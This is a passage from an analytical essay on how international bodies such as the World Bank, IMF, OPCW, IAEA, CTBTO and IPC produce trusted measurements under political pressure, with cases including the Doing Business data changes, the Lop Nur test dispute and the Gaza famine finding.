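The IMF's own interests may also matter. Countries that owed it a larger share of its outstanding loans received lower inflation forecasts, though only under one of the two statistical methods. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", since a gloomy forecast for a large borrower would make the loan look like a mistake. Countries with fixed exchange rates also received forecasts that were too low. IMF staff may have feared that predicting high inflation would start a run on the currency, or they may just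 have had too much faith in fixed exchange rates. The first explanation would be an example of the difficulty described earlier, in which a body that favours no country still cares about the effects of its report.

Dreher and colleagues admit that their statistics cannot show intent. IMF insiders had told them that staff adjust the forecasts, but honest errors of judgement would produce the same pattern in the data. They are also cautious about reform, since powerful governments may pay for international institutions partly because they expect to be able to influence them. If so, the alternative to a politically influenced institution may be no institution at all.

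### How China kept its rank in *Doing Business*

An investigation of the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports can show how pressure affects a particular number, which statistics of this kind cannot. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents the results.

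In 2017 the Bank was trying to persuade its members to give it more capital, and China was unhappy with its rank of 78th. Senior Chinese officials repeatedly complained about the rank to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other leaders. The investigators did not accuse the officials of anything improper, since many governments complained about their ranks. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. China had improved in absolute terms, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

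A manager approved that draft for printing on 16 October. The next day, two of Kim's aides told the team to work out China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked the team to try using only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have raised some of China's competitors. A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the least damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank returned to 78th. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, approved the changes by email but told the investigators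 that he did not remember doing so.

In 2019 the draft list of countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. An employee went to Jordan to look for errors and reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said the idea had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department. One of the changes also altered the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but did not affect its rank. The investigators found no sign that the president's office or the Bank's board was involved this time. The same edition also had irregularities in the data for Azerbaijan, which Djankov had told the team to scrutinise.

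Georgieva, who headed the IMF by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed with them (AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021)). The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office.

The team could restore China's rank without inventing a figure. Experts disagreed about the effect of one of the Chinese laws in question, and the team had chosen the stricter reading before the pressure began. The change was improper because the team looked for such doubts only in one country's data, after seeing the result. A reader of the published report could not have detected this. The small change in score also mattered much more because the Bank turned scores into ranks, and many countries scored close to China.

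The Bank also had other dealings with the governments it was grading. It wanted China's support for the capital increase. It sold advice to Saudi Arabia, and after that country's disappointing result in the 2019 edition, Bank staff tried to work *Doing Business* into its advisory contracts there. The staff who compiled the rankings had no protection from colleagues responsible for the Bank's other business.

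According to the World Bank (2021), the alterations for China were published in October 2017, but management paused the Doing Business series only after irregularities were reported internally in June 2020. The Bank ended the series in September 2021. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, had already warned that the rankings were easy to manipulate. Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* presents the affair as proof that he was right, though he is not a neutral source.

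The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready* (B-READY), first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for different aspects of business regulation and public services but no overall ranking, so officials can no longer pursue a higher overall rank as they did in 2017. The Bank also publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. This lets them detect a change in the arithmetic, but not necessarily a choice between two defensible readings of a law. Detecting that would require a record of who made the choice, when and why.

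### A public threat to leave

The pressure on *Doing Business* came to light only through an investigation, whereas the United States has pressured the International Energy Agency (IEA) in public. Governments and investors plan using the IEA's scenarios of future energy demand. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw from it. He objected to its projections that oil demand would soon peak. That November, in its *World Energy Outlook*, the agency brought back a scenario based only on current policies, which it had dropped in 2020. In this scenario, demand for oil and gas keeps growing until 2050.

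The timing is what we would expect if the agency had given way, but it is weak evidence that it did. A projection that assumes no new policies can be useful, and the agency published it alongside others, including one in which oil demand peaks around 2030. Adding a scenario is also a smaller concession than changing the figures in an existing one. We cannot tell from the published scenarios whether the agency would have restored this one without the threat, which is the important question. Once a large member has threatened to leave, even a choice made on technical grounds may look like a concession.

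### Inspectors on loan

Who pays the individual inspectors can matter as much as who funds the organisation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed weapons specialists immediately, and most of them worked for governments, so governments lent them and usually kept paying their salaries. Governments also supplied intelligence, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane. This help let UNSCOM start quickly and find things Iraq had hidden.

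It also raised doubts about the inspectors' loyalties. Iraq had long accused them of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. The reports did not cause the breakdown, which followed years of disputes over access, but they gave governments that already doubted UNSCOM a good reason to oppose sending it back.

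The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 made the new inspectors international civil servants and asked for recruits from as many countries as possible. The UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them his inspectors' information in return. Iraq's oil sales funded the inspections through an account that the UN controlled. Iraq therefore paid for its own inspection, as the Gujarat plants had paid for their audits, but it could not choose the inspectors or withhold their pay.

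This kind of independence had drawbacks. UNMOVIC had to train people, whereas UNSCOM could borrow them, and an intelligence agency that gets nothing in return has less reason to share its best leads. It is hard to say whether the new rules made the findings more credible. By the time inspectors returned in November 2002, the United States was threatening to invade, and governments' responses to the inspectors depended heavily on what they thought about a war.

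### Which protections have measured effects

Of these protections, only the Gujarat package has a measured effect on the accuracy of reports. The studies of bond ratings and IMF forecasts measure how much results favour a payer or a powerful member, but neither tests a remedy. The case for international staff contracts, one-way intelligence and B-READY's open data rests on individual episodes and on reasoning about motives. Those episodes are also a biased sample. The *Doing Business* team's failure to resist pressure led to a long investigation, but a team that refused a similar request would probably have left no public record.

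Many treaty bodies have rough equivalents of two parts of the Gujarat reform, because members pay into a common budget and the inspected state does not hire its own inspector. Unannounced checks on a random sample of the measurers' work are less common. Forecasts can be checked in a similar way once the outcome is known, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Forecasts Evaluation 2014* (2014) included a separate background paper on countries with IMF programmes. In Gujarat, the check required only a second engineer at the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks. Such checks are much harder to arrange when the evidence may be gone before a second visit, or when the inspected government has to agree to one.

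## How do methods and quality checks make results acceptable across borders?

Checking measurements across borders takes more preparation than the engineers' visits in Gujarat did, because governments must first agree on what to measure, how to measure it and how to test the laboratories. They have done this in several technical fields, from weights and lengths, which cause little political trouble, to chemical and nuclear weapons.

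### Comparing national standards

Most industrial countries have a national metrology institute, a laboratory that keeps the country's reference standards for mass, voltage and other quantities. Manufacturers and testing laboratories calibrate their instruments against these standards. Exporters benefit from mutual recognition, under which one country accepts measurements made in another, subject to agreed checks.

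In 1999, the International Committee for Weights and Measures drew up an arrangement to make measurement results acceptable across borders, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (BIPM, 1999). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates the work.

An institute that joins takes part in key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same object or quantity. Typically the object travels from one institute to the next, and each reports its result before it sees the others'. The institute also needs a quality system, meaning written procedures, records and regular checks on its own work. Finally, it declares what it can measure and how accurately. Its regional metrology organisation reviews these claims, sometimes by sending specialists from other institutes. A joint committee of all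 the regions then analyses them before they enter a public database.

A key comparison produces a reference value. The database shows how far each institute's result was from that value, and the uncertainty of that difference. Only the most experienced laboratories normally take part in the worldwide comparisons. The rest join regional ones, and a few take part in both so that the results can be linked.

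Two laboratories will almost never get exactly the same result, so they need a rule for deciding whether a difference matters. Each states an expanded uncertainty, a margin on either side of its result that it is about 95% confident contains the true value. Metrologists then divide the difference between the results by the combined margin:

score = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. The comparison is satisfactory if the score is from −1 to 1.

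Suppose two institutes weigh the same 100 g weight. One finds it 20 micrograms too heavy, give or take 30, and the other finds it 30 micrograms too light, give or take 40. The results differ by 50 micrograms, and the combined margin is √(900 + 1,600), also 50. Dividing the difference by the combined margin gives a score of exactly 1, so they just pass. If the second institute had claimed a margin of only 10 micrograms, the score would have been about 1.6 and the comparison would have failed. If it had claimed 120, the score would have been about 0.4.

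A laboratory can nearly always pass a key comparison by claiming a large enough uncertainty, but that uncertainty is part of its published capability, and customers who need precise calibrations will go elsewhere. If an institute cannot explain a significant deviation in a key comparison, the database records it, and the institute must either withdraw the calibration service or publish a larger uncertainty for it. This gives laboratories a reason to state their uncertainty honestly.

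A good score shows only that two laboratories agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer if both use the same flawed method. According to the 1999 text, the reference value is not always the best available estimate, and one participant's result may be closer to the truth.

The directors of the institutes sign the arrangement, which is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations in national or international law. Regulators in the same country do not have to follow it. It has still grown a great deal. *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), by the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, reports almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities. By 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). But according to the 1999 text, confidence in measurements already existed "to a large extent". The arrangement is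 therefore good evidence that routine comparison can maintain and extend trust, but much weaker evidence that it can create trust between rivals.

### A duty to accept chemical safety tests

Since 1981, the Mutual Acceptance of Data system has required members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich countries, to accept each other's safety data on chemicals. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have also joined.

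Experts from the member countries agree on test guidelines. A guideline for an animal study, for example, sets out how to choose the doses, how long to run the study and what to measure. A company commissions the test from a laboratory that follows good laboratory practice, a set of rules on how to plan, record and archive a study. The plan must be written before the work starts, one named person must take responsibility for the study, and quality assurance staff who are not working on the study must check it. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and audit some of its completed studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. If a study meets these conditions, the other governments in the system must accept its data.

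Governments can draw their own conclusions from the data. A regulator that receives a foreign study of a pesticide cannot demand that the test be repeated, but it can still ban the pesticide. This probably makes the duty to accept foreign data easier to agree to, because the government gives up only the right to duplicate a measurement. Each member also has a commercial reason to comply, since its own companies want to use their data abroad.

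The OECD's work on chemical safety, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data is a major part, saves more than €309 million a year, according to the current estimate in the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019). *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, breaks this down into €317.9 million of savings minus €8.8 million of costs. It adds that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals because of this work.

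Savings on this scale are plausible because testing one new pesticide ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million, according to the OECD. But the OECD was evaluating its own programme, and relied partly on surveys of the governments and industries that benefit from it. It had earlier estimated savings of €177 million a year, using data from 2006 to 2008. That estimate left out biocides, such as disinfectants, so some of the increase comes from counting more products.

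Good laboratory practice makes it harder to invent or lose data, but it does not guarantee that a test can detect the harm people are worried about. If a guideline does not require laboratories to look for a particular effect, every laboratory may follow it perfectly and still miss that effect. Because members have a duty to accept the resulting data, the omission then affects all of them.

### Laboratories for chemical weapons

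The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. When its inspectors need a sample analysed elsewhere, they send it to national laboratories that the OPCW has designated. Many of these laboratories belong to defence ministries. *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (OPCW, 2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

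To join the list, a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system and either three As or two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. These tests use samples whose content only the organisers know. A laboratory normally has to take one every year to stay on the list. Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026, so they could not receive real samples. They were probably the laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the four that had received at least one C or D since 2023.

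The 58th test, which began in October 2025, shows how strict the grading is. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped evaluate the reports. Of the 25 laboratories competing for a grade, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but still got a D because it did not give enough supporting data for any of them. Laboratories from Russia, China, Iran, Britain and the United States all earned As. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take another test.

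These proficiency test results are useful to governments that distrust each other. An American official may doubt the motives of a Russian military laboratory but can see that it identified the same hidden chemicals as an American one. The earlier models suggest that reputation is a poor guarantee of honesty when a body makes rare accusations that nobody can verify. Proficiency tests partly solve this problem by giving laboratories frequent tasks with known answers.

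A laboratory could still be careful in tests and dishonest in a real case. The OPCW makes this harder by hiding checks among real samples. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a designated laboratory in California, describes how a real case arrives in three unidentified containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. The control contains a known chemical that the laboratory should find, and the blank shows whether it reports chemicals that are absent. Livermore noted that official proficiency tests were less realistic because laboratories were told which container was the blank.

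The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires at least two designated laboratories, chosen by the head of the OPCW, to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The inspected country may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result.

A second laboratory's agreement can make an alarm stronger evidence of a violation. In the invented example used earlier, an alarm with a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate raised the chance of a violation from 10% to 67%. Suppose two laboratories with those same rates make independent errors. In 2,000 cases, both would report 162 of the 200 violations, and both would raise a false alarm in four or five of the other 1,800 cases. A joint alarm would therefore raise the chance of a violation to about 97%. But requiring both laboratories to agree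 would miss 38 violations, compared with 20 for one laboratory alone.

This calculation fails if the laboratories share a source of error. If someone tampered with a sample before the OPCW divided it, both laboratories would honestly report the same misleading result. Governments therefore need to trust the collection and transport of a sample as well as its analysis.

The system has worked in difficult conditions. After the attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013, a United Nations team came under sniper fire but collected samples on its second attempt. Uzumcu (2024), then head of the OPCW, recalls that its laboratory in The Hague split the samples and sent them to two designated laboratories, which both found the nerve agent sarin.

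In 2018 a control sample became part of a dispute. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to analyse the poison. Two laboratories studied samples from the victims and two others studied samples from the scene. Their results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, then announced that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had also found BZ, an incapacitating drug that he said NATO countries had possessed and Russia had not. Uzumcu replied that the OPCW had put an ingredient of BZ in the control sample, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury (Corder, 2018, *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*).

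If Uzumcu was right, the control had worked, since both laboratories had found a chemical they had not been told to expect. But governments could not check his explanation against the laboratories' full reports, which the OPCW withholds to keep the laboratories' identities secret. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Lavrov also confirmed the presence of A-234, the nerve agent at the centre of the case. The method had produced agreement on the main chemical question, but it could not show who had used the poison, which was what Britain and Russia mainly disagreed about.

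### Sampling nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether countries are secretly taking nuclear material from civilian use to make weapons. They cannot measure every item, so the agency has defined how much missing material matters and how soon it needs to detect the loss.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Timeliness goals depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The agency traditionally aims to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

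Suppose a store contains 100 sealed items, each declared to hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, the country would have to replace the contents of ten of them. The inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

If they check n items at random, the chance that they miss any particular falsified item is 1 − n/100. The chance that they miss all ten is approximately this number multiplied by itself ten times, and they want it to be no more than 10%:

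(1 − n/100)¹⁰ = 0.10

n = 100 × (1 − 0.10^(1/10)) ≈ 20.6

They should therefore check 21 items. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. The exact calculation gives 20 in this example, because checking 20 items leaves a 9.5% chance of missing all ten.

The number of checks rises quickly when a country needs to falsify fewer items:

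| Plutonium per item | Items emptied to obtain 8 kg | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 21 | 7 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 37 | 13 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 69 | 30 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 90 | 50 |

The definition of a significant quantity therefore directly affects how many items inspectors must check. Some critics have argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less than 8 kg of plutonium. If the threshold were 4 kg, a country would need only five of the 0.8 kg items, and inspectors would have to check 37 items instead of 21.

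The example also assumes that inspectors always recognise a falsified item they measure. If they recognised it only 90% of the time, they would need to check 23 items. A country might also remove a little material from many items, which would require more precise measurements to detect. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines another simplification, that every item contains the same amount. When the amounts vary, a country can choose the fullest items and falsify fewer, so the paper treats the number of falsified items as uncertain.

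Random selection also has a political advantage. A country that knows the formula still cannot predict which items the inspectors will choose, and it cannot easily claim that they chose items to embarrass it.

### What the systems have in common

All these systems define what they are measuring before anyone sees a result. Metrologists compare stated quantities, chemical regulators use agreed tests, weapons laboratories look for identifiable substances, and nuclear inspectors check whether a set amount of material is missing. Governments can still dispute the definitions, but they are harder to change to suit one case. The World Bank team did not face this constraint when it altered China's score in *Doing Business*.

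The procedures are also fixed in advance, and the people who carry them out are tested. Key comparisons and proficiency tests do this directly, while inspections of chemical laboratories focus on their records. In nuclear safeguards, the agency's outside laboratories must also show that they can measure control samples correctly. These checks resemble the engineers' visits in Gujarat, except that they often take place between institutions from rival countries.

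None of this proves that the checks caused governments to accept the results, because nobody has randomly assigned checks to international agreements. Checks may be easier to introduce where the science is mature and governments already want to cooperate. Mutual Acceptance of Data, for example, gives every member a commercial benefit, whereas a country accused of using nerve agents gains nothing by accepting the finding. The strongest evidence that a shared method can work between adversaries is narrow. Laboratories from rival powers take the same OPCW tests, and Russia and Britain agreed on the main chemical found in Salisbury.

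### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. Inspectors found no evidence that any of it was missing. After the war, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, including uranium enrichment equipment at sites Iraq had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the same complex where they had been checking declared material.

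The sampling method could only test what Iraq had declared. In the example above, checking 21 of the 100 listed items gives a 90% chance of finding a falsified one, if it is on the list. For an item in an undeclared building, the chance is zero however many listed items the inspectors check. The agency could correctly conclude that all the declared material was there, but governments that took this to mean Iraq had no weapons programme were mistaken.

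Timeliness was a problem even for the declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The war interrupted it. An inspection can confirm that material is present on the day of the visit, but a country willing to break its commitments may plan to use it before the next inspection.

In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help close the gap. Countries that adopt it declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors can swab surfaces and send the samples to laboratories that can detect microscopic traces of nuclear material. But adoption is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Its dispute with the agency is partly about undeclared sites.

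Even with wider access, the inspectors have no complete list of secret buildings to sample at random. They choose where to look using satellite images, trade records and information from governments, including intelligence. They can calculate their chance of finding a falsified item in a store but not their chance of finding a secret site, so governments have more room to dispute both the choice of site and what the findings there mean.

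## How much should a measurement body publish?

Governments that act on findings about secret sites trust the inspectors' judgement. A body that publishes more of its work lets outsiders check some of that judgement. It can publish some parts of the work and withhold others, and each part lets outsiders check something different.

### Five kinds of openness

| What the body publishes | What an outsider can check | What it costs |
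|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as seismic records | Whether the same data support another conclusion | It can reveal commercial or military secrets, and people with a case to make may misread it |
| Methods, such as thresholds and sampling rules | Whether the body followed its rules or changed them for one case | A cheat learns what the body is likely to miss |
| Reasoning from data to finding | Which steps rest on evidence and which on judgement | It takes time, may expose sources, and shows critics the weakest step |
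| Dissent among the experts | How far the experts agreed | Governments can quote the minority, and experts may speak less frankly |
| Interests of the staff, such as employers and funding | Which way the staff might lean | Staff lose privacy, and critics may attack them personally |

Publishing one kind of information does not make up for withholding another. Open data alone, for example, would not have exposed the World Bank's change to China's rank. Declaring interests is probably the easiest of the five, and it helps even when a body can publish little else, because governments can then take those interests into account when they judge its findings.

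### The test-ban network

The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, gives governments its raw data and leaves them to judge whether a nuclear test took place. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating in February 2026, according to the CTBTO. Of the planned stations, 170 are seismic and record tremors in the ground, 11 are hydroacoustic and detect explosions in the oceans, and 60 are infrasound stations that pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also meant to detect xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. Only radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear, but they may take weeks to reach a station, and a well-sealed test may release none.

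The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Software there looks for sudden rises in energy above the background noise, then searches for a single place and time that would explain the signals at several stations. Analysts review the results and issue a bulletin of events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of the bulletin's events start from the software's list and that analysts find the rest in other ways. States that have signed the treaty can receive both the bulletin and the raw data.

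The country that hosts a station usually runs it, and that country may itself be under suspicion. Each station therefore signs its data digitally with a secret key stored in its equipment, so anyone with the matching public key can tell if the data was later altered. A signature cannot stop a host from withholding data, however. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) quotes a 2020 State Department report as saying that China had frequently blocked the flow of data from its stations. A CTBTO spokeswoman said in April 2020 that there had been no interruptions since the previous August. China could not cut off the station that matters most in the Lop Nur dispute, because it is in Kazakhstan.

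Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about the nature of an event (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). This suits governments that have their own intelligence and do not want an international official to overrule them. Governments without seismologists still get the centre's analysis.

The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below 1,000 tonnes of TNT and took place when many stations were still missing. It picked up clear radioactive traces after only two tests, in Canada about two weeks after the 2006 test and in Japan about eight weeks after the 2013 test. This record is good evidence that the network can detect tests of that size, but it is little evidence about whether the network's findings can persuade anyone, because North Korea announced the tests itself.

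In 1997, shared data helped change the US government's mind about a suspected Russian nuclear test, though it had not yet formally accused Russia. American officials had suspected a test that August after a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside government used records from several countries to place the tremor under the sea, about 130 km from the site. By November, a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA had agreed that it was not a nuclear test.

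### What the data showed about June 2020

Floyd, the CTBTO's head, made two statements on the Lop Nur dispute that were hard to reconcile. In the first, which the CTBTO (2026) released on 6 February, he said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test and called this a "determination". In the second, he confirmed two small tremors. Both can be true, but someone who read only the first might have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing. Osugi finds the change unexplained and suggests that Washington and the CTBTO may have been in contact.

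A simpler explanation is that the alleged test was too small for the centre's bulletin to list reliably. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4.0. The alleged test had a magnitude of 2.75, so it shook the ground about one-eighteenth as much as a magnitude 4.0 event would. The only event the bulletin listed in the area that day was an unrelated tremor of magnitude 3.9, more than an hour later. Before American officials gave a time for the alleged test, Jeffrey Lewis, an independent analyst, told NPR (2026) that he had also found no sign of a test in public seismic data. Once officials gave the time, the CTBTO's analysts knew exactly where to look in the raw records.

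An all-clear from instruments that would probably miss a blast is almost worthless. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a small blast has violated a treaty, and the monitoring network never gives false alarms but would report only 5% of such blasts. In 2,000 cases, the network would miss 190 of the 200 violations and correctly report nothing in the other 1,800. Violations would make up 190 of the 1,990 all-clears, so an all-clear would lower the chance of a violation only from 10% to about 9.5%.

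The CTBTO's data are available outside the organisation, so others could analyse the signal themselves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, published its analysis on 19 February. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and Osugi report its findings.

| Question | United States | CTBTO | NORSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the instruments record? | A single explosion | Two very small events, 12 seconds apart | A small signal |
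| Where was it? | The Lop Nur test site | Two approximate positions | The Lop Nur region, but the exact place is uncertain |
| How large was it? | About 10 tonnes, if not muffled | Far below 500 tonnes | About 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Was it an explosion? | Almost certainly | Impossible to assess with this data alone | Possibly, but an earthquake could look similar |
| Was it a nuclear test? | Yes | Impossible to assess with this data alone | Impossible to confirm or refute |

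Explosions tend to produce compression waves that are strong compared with the sideways-shaking waves that follow them, and NORSAR saw this pattern. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, as Ben Dando of NORSAR explained in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

Two tremors in quick succession might also mean that a blast had made its own underground chamber collapse. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an analysis for a German think tank, thinks this strengthens the suspicion of a nuclear test. The CTBTO's estimated locations for the two tremors are about 60 km apart. That would rule out a collapse if the estimates were accurate, but with so little data they could easily be off by that much.

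The estimated size depends on whether China muffled the blast. Setting off an explosion in an underground chamber in rock can make it look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a signal that looks like 10 tonnes could come from 200 to 400 tonnes. Rombach argues that a blast this large was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. But this argument assumes a muffled explosion, which is what the United States has to prove. If nothing was muffled, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive could produce the same signal, as Christopher Wright, another independent analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

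The tremor's value as evidence also depends on how American officials found it. It is useful evidence if they learned from intelligence that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020 and then found a tremor at the right time, but much weaker if they searched years of records for something suspicious, because there were so many tremors to choose from. Kitov searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June for weak signals that resembled those of earlier events. His software found 30 candidate events across a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts would still have to review them, and Kitov thinks that mining and other industry caused most of them.

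Ford infers that American officials had intelligence, since they also said that China had been preparing larger tests. He is a former senior State Department official who supports small American tests, so he is not neutral, but his inference is reasonable. On 23 February, the United States offered what it called declassified details, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In August, Rombach still considered the public evidence inconclusive.

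China probably has better data as well. Its earthquake agency runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners, and Paul Richards, a Columbia University geophysicist, told Science that more detailed records could settle the matter. The CTBTO could publish everything it has without resolving the dispute, because the two governments probably hold the most useful evidence.

### Why nuclear inspectors keep their data confidential

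The IAEA does nearly the opposite, keeping its inspection data confidential and publishing its conclusions. Its standard agreement with a state requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share inspection details with its governing board and the staff who need them, but other governments and the public do not normally receive them. It can publish a summary of a state's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the state agrees.

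Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its findings. For some countries it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and for others only that the material they declared did. The public cannot see the measurements behind either conclusion.

States had several reasons to insist on this. When they negotiated the standard agreement around 1970, West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would carry industrial secrets to foreign competitors. Knowing where a country stores plutonium would help thieves and, in a war, enemies choosing targets. Inspectors may also learn how to build enrichment equipment or even parts of a weapon, and publishing this could help another country make a bomb. If the agency published its data, states would probably let its inspectors see less.

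The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the agency. A government with spy satellites can compare the agency's conclusions with its own information, but one without them cannot. The test-ban network, by contrast, gives both the same data. The inspected state knows what the inspectors saw and can protest if they misreport it, but it has no reason to protest a mistake in its favour, so this check protects the inspected state more than it protects everyone else.

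Confidential reports often leak. Journalists usually obtain the International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly reports on Iran within hours, so the public can read its estimates of how much enriched uranium Iran has. These reports explain some of the agency's reasoning, but not enough for a reader to repeat the measurements.

Confidential data can also make governments demand more openness about methods. Around 2012, the agency was expanding its use of an approach in which it plans inspections by looking at each state as a whole, drawing partly on information from other governments. Russia and several other states objected that they could not tell how the agency would reach its conclusions. The long explanations the agency issued in 2013 and 2014 addressed some of these concerns but could not show how inspectors had weighed the evidence in any particular country.

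### Published thresholds and the famine in Gaza

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of United Nations agencies, charities and intergovernmental bodies, publishes the rules that connect its data to its findings. It grades hunger on a scale from 1 to 5. An area is in famine when it passes three thresholds:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
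- At least 30% of young children have acute malnutrition, judged by their weight for their height.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

When analysts think an area has reached famine, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts examines the evidence. It can find famine "with reasonable evidence" if the data clearly meet two of the three thresholds and the experts judge that the area has probably passed the third. The IPC publishes the committee's reasoning and its members' names.

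In June 2024 the committee declined to endorse an American-funded analysis that famine was possible in northern Gaza, because it found the evidence too uncertain. On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced that it had found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City.

Israel rejected the finding. Its officials said that the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold to 15%, ignored the threshold for deaths, and used partial data, some of it from sources linked to Hamas. The IPC replied that the 15% threshold was for a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm, which health workers can take with a tape when they cannot properly measure weight and height. It said that this was an established standard it had used elsewhere. The figure appears in earlier editions of its manual, so outsiders could check that the IPC had not invented it for Gaza.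 They could still question how well arm measurements match those based on weight and height, since the relationship varies between populations.

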